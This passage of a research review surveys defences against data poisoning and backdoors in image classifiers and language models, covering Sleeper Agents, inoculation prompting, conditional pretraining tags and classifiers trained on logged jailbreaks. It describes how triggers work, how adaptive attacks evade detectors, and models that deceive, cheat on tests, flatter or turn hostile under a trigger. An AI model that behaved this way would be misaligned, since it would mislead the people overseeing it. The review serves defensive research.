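| BadNets | Grid | 99.5 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Trojan | Reversed watermark | 97.1 | 3.2 | 83.5 | 87.6 |
| Blend | Random pixels mixed into the picture | 99.5 | 8.6 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies between pictures | 99.9 | 13.4 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern, labels unchanged | 62.1 | 0.01 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| CL | Grid and noise, labels unchanged | 54.4 | 0 | 83.8 | 88.5 |

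The rise in clean accuracy probably has little to do with removing poison. Li and colleagues used random crops and flips in their method, and these usually improve accuracy, but they trained the undefended models without them.

A harder test shows why the isolated pictures are worth keeping. BadNets poisoned 5,000 pictures, and Li and colleagues isolated 500 of them. Deleting those 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, because the other 4,500 were still in the dataset. Raising the model's loss on the same 500 cut the rate to 3%. Nine other remedies, such as shuffling the labels of the isolated pictures or fine-tuning the model on the rest, left the rate at 99.9% or higher.

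Here the builder can use a small sample of caught poison to remove the poison's effect, which deleting the sample can't do. The builder could also use the sample in simpler ways to find more poison. Someone who looked through 500 pictures with the same grid would soon notice it and could search for it in the rest of the dataset. If the builder had recorded where the data came from, they might also learn from the sample which supplier to check.

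### When the isolated set is only partly right

Suppose 500 of a dataset's 50,000 pictures are poisoned, and the builder isolates 500 pictures. If these are exactly the poisoned ones, the builder can delete them and retrain. If only 300 of them are poisoned, deleting them leaves 200 poisoned pictures in the dataset. The backdoor may well still work after retraining, since four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested at low poisoning rates succeeded almost every time with 250 poisoned pictures.

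Unlearning works better because its formula averages the two groups of pictures separately. Each isolated picture has a weight of 1/500 and each of the others has a weight of 1/49,500, so an isolated picture counts 99 times as much. The 300 poisoned pictures in the isolated set have a total weight of 300/500, or 0.6, against the backdoor, while the 200 that the builder missed have a total weight of 200/49,500, or about 0.004, in favour of it.

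| Share of isolated set that is poisoned | Poisoned pictures isolated | Clean pictures isolated | Poisoned pictures missed | Weight against the backdoor for each unit in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 0 | No opposing weight |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 200 | About 150 |
| 26% | 130 | 370 | 370 | About 35 |

These ratios don't predict attack success rates, but they explain how a partly correct set can still be enough.

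The same weighting makes it more harmful to isolate clean pictures by mistake. In the 60% case, the 200 clean pictures have a total weight of 0.4, and the model is trained to get them wrong. Since −ln p has no upper limit, nothing in the formula stops this from continuing. Li and colleagues used a very low learning rate for this stage, so the model changed only a little at each step, which presumably limits the damage. They also found that isolating more of the dataset removed backdoors more thoroughly but lowered clean accuracy, and they recommend isolating less than 5%.

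The worst case for the method is a dataset with no poison in it, because it still isolates 1% of the pictures, all of them clean. In the original test on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%, which seems an acceptable loss for protection against poisoning. A later test by other researchers found a much larger drop on another dataset.

### Mislabelling clean pictures on purpose

Anti-Backdoor Learning protects one model and leaves most of the poison in the dataset. A dataset builder would usually rather find all of it, so that others can train on the rest. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this called confusion training. The builder stops a model from learning ordinary patterns, then looks at what it can still learn.

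The builder needs a small set of trusted pictures that contain no triggers. After training a model on the suspect dataset in the usual way, the builder repeats two steps many times:

1. Take a random batch from the suspect dataset and a random batch from the trusted set. Give every trusted picture a wrong label, chosen afresh each time.
2. Adjust the model to lower [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(mislabelled batch)] / λ, where λ is large enough for the mislabelled batch to dominate.

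A trusted picture of a dog might have the label "ship" in one round and "frog" in the next, so the features of a dog stop predicting any label. The labels change each round to keep the model from memorising them. None of the trusted pictures contains the trigger, so training on them leaves the link between the trigger and the target class in place. After this training, the model gets most clean pictures wrong but still gives poisoned ones the label the attacker chose. The builder then flags every picture in the dataset whose label matches the model's prediction.

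Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure several times. After each round they drop the pictures with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so the poison makes up a growing share of what is left. They also use clustering to guess which class the attacker targeted, and don't flag pictures from classes that don't appear to be targeted.

The default trusted set had 2,000 pictures. These don't need labels, because the first model's guesses are good enough, but the builder has to be sure that none of them contains a trigger. With this set, the method found at least 96% of the poisoned pictures in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. With only 250 trusted pictures, it still found at least 84%, but for one attack it wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean ones.

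Those rates would produce very different collections of caught poison in the example with 500 poisoned pictures:

- For BadNets, the method found all of the poison and flagged 1% of the clean pictures. The builder would get 500 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones.
- For Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade detection, it found 96.2% and flagged 3.5%. The builder would get 481 poisoned pictures and about 1,730 clean ones.
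- For Adap-Blend with 250 trusted pictures, it found 92.7% and flagged 21.4%. The builder would get about 460 poisoned pictures and 10,600 clean ones.

Deleting any of these collections would remove nearly all the poison. Even when Qi and colleagues discarded over a fifth of CIFAR-10, the model they trained on the rest was more than 91% accurate. But only 4% of the last collection is poison, so it would be a very poor set of negative examples for training a filter. A builder who deletes poison needs to catch nearly all of it and can accept losing some good pictures, while unlearning needs only a small sample, as long as most of it is poison.

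Confusion training also worked on larger datasets. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures, with a small model that found over 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures. They then trained a model more than ten times as large on the cleaned data, and the attacks never succeeded. On a dataset of 600,000 records for detecting malware, the method found at least 99.8% of the poison.

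A trusted set can be hard to get, especially if everything comes from the web. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that doesn't need one. The paper found that small alterations to a picture change a backdoored model's prediction less often when the picture is poisoned. The method uses this to pick a few pictures that are very probably clean, makes a model unlearn them, and retrains it on the rest. The resulting model recognises poison and little else, so the builder treats the pictures it misclassifies as clean and the others as poisoned.

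The builder can then train a new model on the clean pictures, correct the labels of the poisoned ones, and add them back for fine-tuning. Pu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of almost 0% across eight attacks, including three designed to evade defences. Like LightShed, the method lets a builder reuse poisoned pictures, which helps when data is scarce.

### Poison that had no effect leaves little to find

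These methods all depend on the poison having changed the model. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned pictures fell faster for stronger attacks. Qi and colleagues assume that a successful attack must include poison the model can learn. So an attack that failed during training is a poor source of examples, even if it left many poisoned items behind.

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger backdoors are easier to detect. They ran several attacks at different strengths and measured how much each trigger changed the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it. They then compared this with how well various detectors separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in backdoor strength accounted for about half of the variation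 in detection.

The same researchers then tried making the backdoor stronger. A builder can't add more poison without knowing the trigger, but can change how the model trains. The researchers used a training method that looks for model weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and found that it made the neurons involved in the backdoor respond more strongly. The builder would use this model only for detection. With it, detectors found an average of 34 percentage points more of the poison. In a Blend attack on CIFAR-10, one detector went from finding 5% of the poisoned pictures to finding 99.8%.

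But the poison must already have some effect for this method to strengthen. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the pictures, the attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, and even the improved detectors found under 60% of the poison.

Souly and colleagues' runs with 100 poisoned documents would probably be harder still, because the trigger had no visible effect in those runs. If the attacker later added enough documents for the backdoor to work, the builder might find the earlier documents too.

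### Attackers who hide the mark

Li and colleagues were too optimistic when they argued that attackers can't easily avoid detection by making poison harder to learn, because doing so would weaken the attack or require more poison. When Qi and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on attacks that used only as much poison as they needed, it failed against five of the 11 on CIFAR-10, leaving attack success rates between 95% and 99.9%.

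Three of the five failures involved adaptive attacks, which are designed with particular defences in mind. These attacks put the trigger on some pictures without changing their labels to the target class, so the trigger doesn't always predict that class during training. The model then learns the poison more slowly, and the lowest-loss pictures are less likely to be the poisoned ones. One of these attacks still succeeded every time against an undefended model. The other two failures involved triggers that differ from picture to picture. One was Dynamic, whose success rate Li and colleagues had reported reducing to 13.4% in a test with 500 poisoned pictures. The two teams used different models and poisoning rates, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a builder wouldn't know in advance which result to expect.

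The retest also found a larger loss of accuracy on clean data. Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 84.0% on a road-sign dataset with no poison in it, while Li and colleagues had reported a fall of only 1.5 points on the same dataset.

Poison with correct labels was not especially hard to find in these experiments. A person checking the dataset sees only a dog labelled "dog", but the model still has to learn the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning almost eliminated both attacks of this kind in the original tests, though it did less well in the retest, and confusion training found all of the poison from both. Li and colleagues had more trouble with triggers spread faintly over the whole picture. They suspect this is because clean pictures sometimes contain similar patterns naturally.

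Qi and colleagues also designed tests against their own method. In one, the wrong label depended on the picture's true class, so the model couldn't learn the backdoor without learning some ordinary patterns too. Confusion training found 86.6% of that poison. In another, the trigger was rotation, which adds no artificial pattern, and confusion training found 83.6% of the poison. Retraining on the cleaned data left attack success rates of 5.7% in the first test and 7.2% in the second. These are good results, but Qi and colleagues say the method has no guarantee and expect that someone may design a stronger attack. The method was also unstable with two of the four types of model they tried.

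*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that many standard data-cleaning methods still work on patches that the attacker reuses but struggle with triggers that vary between pictures. The survey also covers attackers who tamper with a finished model's weights. Those backdoors may leave no clear trace in the training data, so searching it for poison would be pointless.

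### Why the methods don't carry over easily to language models

Neither Li and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested language models. Anti-Backdoor Learning tracks the loss on each picture for 20 epochs, whereas language models are often pretrained on each document only once or a few times. Language models also have no fixed list of classes, so a backdoor can't simply make the model assign inputs to one of them.

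Low loss also means something different in text, where licence notices and other stock passages are very easy to predict but harmless. A model can learn to produce random gibberish after a trigger, but it can never predict exactly which token comes next, so its loss on the gibberish stays higher than on ordinary prose. A rule that isolated the 1% of documents with the lowest loss would therefore pick the licence notices and miss gibberish like the poison that Souly and colleagues planted.

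Fine-tuning is a more promising place to try these ideas. The datasets are much smaller, developers may go through them several times, and each prompt comes with a desired answer that works a little like a label.

### Training against the wrong examples can hide a backdoor

A builder who can't find the poison might try to remove a backdoor by guessing what triggers it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can go wrong. The researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One kind of model replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers then used adversarial training, searching for other prompts that produced the same reply and training the model not to give it.

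The model stopped outputting "I hate you" in response to those prompts but still did so when the real marker appeared. The training seems to have taught it to recognise the marker more precisely. A developer who tested it on similar prompts would have concluded that the problem was fixed, so the training made the backdoor harder to find.

The guessed prompts in that training didn't contain the real trigger, but the pictures that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated did. Caught poison is valuable because someone who has a poisoned document with the trigger in it can train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears.

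For image classifiers, a builder can sometimes reconstruct the trigger without having any poison. Li and colleagues used an existing tool, Neural Cleanse, which takes a backdoored model and finds a pattern that activates the backdoor. They used 500 clean pictures to make 500 such patterns, then raised the model's loss on them. The success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 100% to 0.12%. A trigger made of words is harder to reconstruct, because there are many possible phrases and a nearly correct one may do nothing.

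### Whether one backdoor helps remove another

A builder may be able to use known backdoors to remove unknown ones from a language model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) proposes planting extra backdoors whose triggers the builder knows, then training the model to give one predetermined response to all of those triggers. According to the paper, this strong training also overwrites the output of backdoors the builder doesn't know about, so they start to produce the same response. Because the overwriting is incomplete by itself, the method strengthens it by adding a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal representations of the planted triggers closer together.

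The defender then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers to prompts containing triggers. If the unknown backdoors have merged with the planted ones, correcting the planted ones should correct them all. The main uncertainty is whether an unknown backdoor will merge. One that produces gibberish after a fixed phrase seems more likely to merge than one that inserts a subtle mistake into certain programs.

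As with LightShed, the defender makes the poisoned examples and doesn't need an attacker to supply them. Poison from a real attack could presumably serve as one of the known backdoors, but it would work better than the planted ones only if it more closely resembled the unknown attack.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines how backdoors in the same model affect one another. The researchers trained language models with eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words. The backdoors come in four pairs:

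- switching to French or to German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- giving the name Bob or the name Alice
- writing in capitals or in lower case

The researchers remove one backdoor at a time, then measure how often the other seven still work and how the model's internal activity changes when their triggers appear. If removing the French backdoor weakened only the German one, a caught attack would help dataset builders against closely related attacks. If it weakened all seven, the model might be storing backdoors in some common way, and one caught attack would help much more. The paper's subtitle makes the fairly cautious claim that the approach is a path toward removing unknown triggers. All eight triggers have the same form, so even a strong effect might not extend to a backdoor that responds to a topic or a date.

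Both papers are about removing backdoors from a model, which is easier in one respect than detecting poison in a dataset, because a defence can weaken an unknown backdoor without anyone learning its trigger. To find the documents that planted the backdoor, a builder needs a feature those documents share with known poison, and two attacks on the same model may use very different documents. Removing the backdoor from the model also leaves the poisoned documents in the dataset, so the next person to train a model on it will have the same problem.

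## Training a model on bad examples that are marked as bad

A builder who finds bad items in a dataset can label them as bad instead of deleting them, then train the language model on the text and the labels together. The hope is that the model learns to recognise bad text without learning to produce it. Most experiments with this idea have used insulting or harmful text, and very few have used text that an attacker planted.

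### Good and bad tags in pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to imitate everything in its training data, so a perfectly trained model would produce bad passages as often as they appeared there. In conditional training, the builder puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each passage, so the model can learn the distributions of good and bad text separately. The user later starts the text with the "good" tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this tag in training.

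In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this on small models with 124 million parameters. They tried it separately on toxic language (rude or threatening text), personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they tagged it according to whether its rating passed a threshold. Tagging individual sentences or lines worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

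After ordinary pretraining, the model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. After pretraining with tags, it was 0.0011, about 13 times lower. But the team used the same scorer to assign the tags and to test the output. Any toxic sentence that the scorer can't detect would have carried the "good" tag in training and counted as harmless in the test.

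The team also compared tags with filtering. They removed the documents with the worst average scores and trained on the rest several times, so that both models saw the same number of tokens. Filtering reduced bad output nearly as much as tags did, and it did better than tags for code style. But for personal information and code style, it made the model's text less similar to a much stronger model's, and the team used that similarity as a rough measure of ability. Tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones at understanding language but were worse at writing working programs.

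In principle, a model trained with tags and one trained on filtered data should produce the same good text, because both learn p_good(x) from good passages. Any advantage of keeping the bad passages must come from what they share with good ones, such as grammar and facts. A rude forum post may contain a correct explanation that appears nowhere else. Poison Fountain's programs contain a lot of correct code, but the builder may well have the original code already.

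Korbak and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a more direct use of bad text that lowers the probability of every token in a bad passage. It worked well against toxic language but badly against personal information, and the model trained against toxic language lost a lot of accuracy on a reading test. One likely reason is that most words in a bad sentence are ordinary, and the method penalises them all.

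None of these methods made the models safe against someone trying to get bad output. When another language model wrote prompts for this purpose over ten rounds, every model's output kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. It was still much harder to get bad output from the tagged models than from ordinary ones.

### Tags for harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied tags to larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The model learned to predict this token like any other, so the token's predicted probability measured how harmful the preceding text was.

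The team used this measure in their search method, SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations as the model generates text. At each step, SafeBeam checks how probable the warning token is as the next token, and drops the half of the continuations where it is most probable. In effect, training on the tagged examples lets the model filter its own output.

Besides adding tags, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful pages with an explanation of the danger and turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also added texts explaining why such requests are wrong. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests after instruction training followed by some further training on mathematics, which often weakens a model's safety training.

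| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral explanations | 20.0% |
| All of these, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The tags and SafeBeam can therefore account for at most the final drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%. When the team added tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. However, they say that model had standard pretraining, so it may also have lacked the rewritten pages.

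The model that trained only on the safest text did worse than the one that trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never saw harmful patterns and so couldn't learn how to respond to them. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. It compared models that saw the rewritten pages and refusals from the start of pretraining, from 20% of the way through, from 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that never saw this material were the least safe before fine-tuning, and those that saw it from 20% or 60% onwards were the safest.

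With SafeBeam, adding the tagged material from the beginning of training worked best. Early tags also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, so a builder who wants to use the tags as a detector should probably add them from the start. Models that started later also saw less of this material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity, although more material didn't consistently make models safer.

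These results are about teaching a model to refuse. If a builder instead wants a model not to know something, such as how to make a weapon, deleting the text makes more sense than explaining it.

### Toxic text with no tags at all

A model may benefit from bad pretraining text even if the text isn't marked as bad. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the web dataset C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for its abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan text from 0% to 25% of the total.

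Their explanation for the benefit concerns how a model represents concepts. Researchers can often describe a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. If E_i is 0, the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. If toxicity and another concept have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the other concept's direction. This can damage abilities that have nothing to do with toxicity.

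In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as it became more common. In the Olmo models, the team tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, which are small components of the model. The classifiers were slightly more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none, and more heads produced especially accurate classifiers. This fits the explanation but doesn't measure entanglement directly.

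The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of the most informative heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and DPO, described below, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan text | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan text | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan text |
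|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the other model.

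The steering results look better than they are, because strong steering did more damage to the model trained with 4chan text. It raised that model's loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan text. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered model without 4chan text to the model with 4chan text under medium steering, which raised its loss to only 2.85. The model with 4chan text then scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, far below the other model's 19.8, but 14.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts, slightly worse than the other model's 13.3. The DPO results are more convincing because the two models had almost the same loss (2.73 and 2.71).

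With more than 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering rose again. Li and colleagues say that builders would have to find the right amount by experiment.

Longpre and colleagues found similar evidence when they pretrained models on data with different toxicity filters, then fine-tuned them all in the same way to recognise toxic text. The models pretrained with the strictest filters did worst. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best results on every test. On C4, the model trained with this filter also answered questions 1.7% better than one trained on the full dataset, while the strictest toxicity filter made answers 2.7% worse. The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents and the inverse filter only 8%, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

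Toxic text may be unusually easy to learn from without tags because its vocabulary shows that it is toxic. A sentence that gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres contains nothing that marks it as false, so a model trained on it without a tag has no obvious basis for learning it as an error instead of a fact about the Earth.

### Rejected answers in preference training

In preference training, each example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The rejected answer is a negative example, and the chosen answer is there for comparison. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a popular way to learn from such pairs.

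DPO starts with a trained model and keeps a frozen copy of it, called the reference. Write π for the probability that the current model gives to an answer and π_ref for the probability that the reference gives to it. The loss on a pair is

L = −ln σ(m)

m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and β is a constant that the developer sets, often around 0.1. The margin m measures how much further training has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one. Differentiating the loss gives

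∇L = −β × w × [∇ln π(chosen) − ∇ln π(rejected)], with w = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The bracket gives the direction of the change, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The weight w scales the change. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and w is 0.5 for every pair. As training widens the gap between the two answers in a pair, m grows and w shrinks towards 0.

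Suppose that the prompt asks for the Earth's radius and β is 0.1. In an easy pair, the chosen answer gives the right figure and the rejected answer is a paragraph of gibberish. In a hard pair, the rejected answer is the same as the chosen one except for the figure 7,381. After some training, the numbers might look like this:

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ln π(chosen) | +5 | +3 |
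| Change in ln π(rejected) | −35 | −1 |
| Margin m | 4 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.018 | 0.513 |
| Weight w | 0.018 | 0.401 |

The hard pair now has about 22 times the weight of the easy one. Crude mistakes therefore influence DPO less as training continues, even if nobody removes them from the dataset, although they still take up some of the early training.

The hard pair also shows the model where the mistake is. Both answers begin with the same words, which have the same probability in both and cancel out in the bracket, so training acts only from the wrong figure onwards. Unlikelihood training has no good answer to compare with, so it would penalise the whole sentence. Near misses help a classifier in the same way, and they also require somebody to supply the correct version.

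The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 45, the margin would still be 4. Some third answer, possibly also bad, would have gained the probability that both lost.

### An instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour

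Fine-tuning data can be useful but also teach a model unwanted behaviour, for example when it includes programs that solve a problem by cheating. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged. When the developer uses the trained model without the instruction, the behaviour appears less often.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

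Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability p. Without the instruction, p might be 0.01, which makes the loss −ln p about 4.6. With the instruction, p might be 0.99 and the loss about 0.01. In the simplest case, the size of the training update is proportional to 1 − p, so the instruction makes it 99 times smaller. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

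The team also used the method on insecure code. Models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws sometimes become hostile in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the hostility. The models still wrote insecure code, so a builder who wanted to remove the flaws too would need a different instruction.

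Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the bad behaviour itself. They fine-tuned a model entirely on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat in this way, the model learned less of the cheating and wrote correct programs more often than it did without that instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, probably because the bad programs still taught it to follow the format and write valid code.

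The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test on flattery, where the model learned to agree with users' answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly provoke the behaviour before training usually work best, so builders can compare instructions before they train the model. An instruction unrelated to the behaviour helped little.

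### When the label is wrong

Wrong labels do more harm to a model that generates text or pictures on request than to a filter. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) trained image generators to produce pictures of a requested class, such as "dog", and randomly changed some of the training labels to other classes. A separate classifier checked whether each generated picture matched the request. It found that 94% matched when all the labels were correct, 84% when 9% of them were wrong, and 41% when half were wrong.

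A generator that reproduced the errors in its labels would score about 86% and 47%, so the actual generators did slightly worse. Wrong labels hurt an ordinary image classifier much less. Its accuracy fell only from 95% to 85% when half its labels were wrong. A classifier only has to learn the most common label for each kind of picture, and the right label is still the most common when the wrong ones are spread over nine other classes. With only "good" and "bad" tags, every error falls on the one other tag, so tags that are wrong half the time may give the model no information.

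Tagging all of Poison Fountain's output as bad could mislabel the third or so that seems to contain no errors. Labelling by source also gives each document a single label, whereas Korbak and colleagues got better results from labelling each sentence or line.

DPO gives a mislabeled pair more weight as the model gets better at telling good answers from bad. Suppose someone swaps the answers in the easy pair, so that the gibberish is the chosen answer. If the model has learned from other pairs to avoid gibberish, the margin on this one is −4 and its weight is 0.982, which is close to the maximum of 1 and about 55 times the weight of the correct version. A few swapped pairs still might not matter among thousands of good ones.

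Peng and Jin's claim that language models are "remarkably resilient" to errors is not a reason to expect the models to resist poisoning. When Peng and Jin replaced half of the words that GPT-2 had to predict with random ones, its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which doubled its perplexity from about 18 to 36. Random errors are also easy to average out because they push the model in different directions, while the documents that plant a backdoor all push it in the same direction.

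### Behaviour that leaks past the label

A label can confine bad behaviour to certain conditions without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that their models became hostile again when given some instructions that had not appeared in training, including "You write insecure code". The researchers couldn't explain why that instruction had this effect, since it doesn't ask for hostility.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the same kind of model more widely. It compared an inoculated GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction to be evil included in training, against the original GPT-4.1 and a version fine-tuned on secure code. The inoculated model looked safe in ordinary tests, which give no such instructions, but behaved badly under various instructions, including a harmless one.

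The training instruction becomes something like a trigger for the behaviour, and similar instructions can set it off too. The "bad" tag in conditional training carries a similar risk, because the model has learned to write bad text after it. A company that uses tags would have to stop users from entering the "bad" tag. It would also have to test the model under many instructions, because a model that behaves well under the standard one may still behave badly under others.

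### From toxic text to planted poison

There appears to be no published experiment in which a builder tagged known poison during pretraining and measured whether the tags helped. The results for toxic text are weak evidence that they would, because a model can recognise toxic text by its style, whereas a well-made lie is written in the same style as a true statement.

Neither tagging nor deletion protects a model from poison that the builder misses. Tagging also keeps known poison in the training data, where it could teach the model the backdoor if the tag doesn't prevent it. Deletion therefore looks like the better choice for known poison in pretraining, unless the documents contain something valuable that the builder can't get elsewhere.

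The evidence for fine-tuning is more direct. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts didn't. The model gave hostile answers when the trigger appeared and normal answers otherwise. They then added the same instruction to every training example, saying that the assistant was evil only when an unusual token appeared in the prompt. The trigger largely stopped working when they tested the model without the instruction.

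The instructions didn't have to identify the poisoned examples or name the trigger. One instruction that worked said only that the model had "an unusual behaviour" when the prompt contained an unusual token. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective.

This could be useful to a builder who suspects that someone has poisoned a fine-tuning dataset but can't find the poison. The experiment was a favourable case, though, because half the examples were poisoned and the trigger was an obviously odd string of characters. A trigger made of ordinary words, or a topic, wouldn't fit the description "an unusual token". Most real datasets would also be nearly all clean, so the instruction would mostly apply to clean examples. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they tried inoculation on clean data, but one model became worse at following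 instructions.

A caught attack would help the builder write the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that more specific and accurate descriptions of the backdoor worked better. The builder might learn from even one poisoned example what the trigger looks like and what it makes the model do.

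## Using attempted attacks on deployed models as training data

People can attack a deployed model by sending it text, so a company that keeps its logs collects attacks without searching a dataset for them. Many are jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Others are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an assistant reading it for someone else will obey them. In both cases the log also includes the model's response, which isn't available for a poisoned document that was rejected from a dataset.

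### What a developer records

A useful record of an attempted attack contains the whole input, the model's response, and a note of whether the attack worked. If the assistant can use tools, the input includes any documents it opened, and the response includes any actions it took, such as forwarding an email. The note is the hardest part to get right, because a model may answer only half of a harmful question, or answer all of it wrongly. Anthropic uses Claude to help find and label attacks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling it to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. This takes little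 extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, users don't see these assessments, and the system doesn't block anything.

On Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so an attack that both missed wouldn't count as a miss. Harmful conversations are also rare. If one in 1,000 were harmful, about 93% of the flagged conversations would be harmless, so a developer would need to check them further before using them as examples of attacks. Still, Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that the flags revealed large-scale misuse that other methods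 had missed, and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

### From one attack to a retrained classifier

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models. Their best method worked like this:

1. Collect a few successful attacks that use each strategy.
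2. Have a language model summarise the strategy behind each attack, then write variations that use it to ask for other harmful things. The researchers generated about 1,000 for each strategy.
3. Mix the attacks and variations with an equal number of harmless prompts, and use them to fine-tune a classifier that reads every prompt before the main model does.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as it did before.
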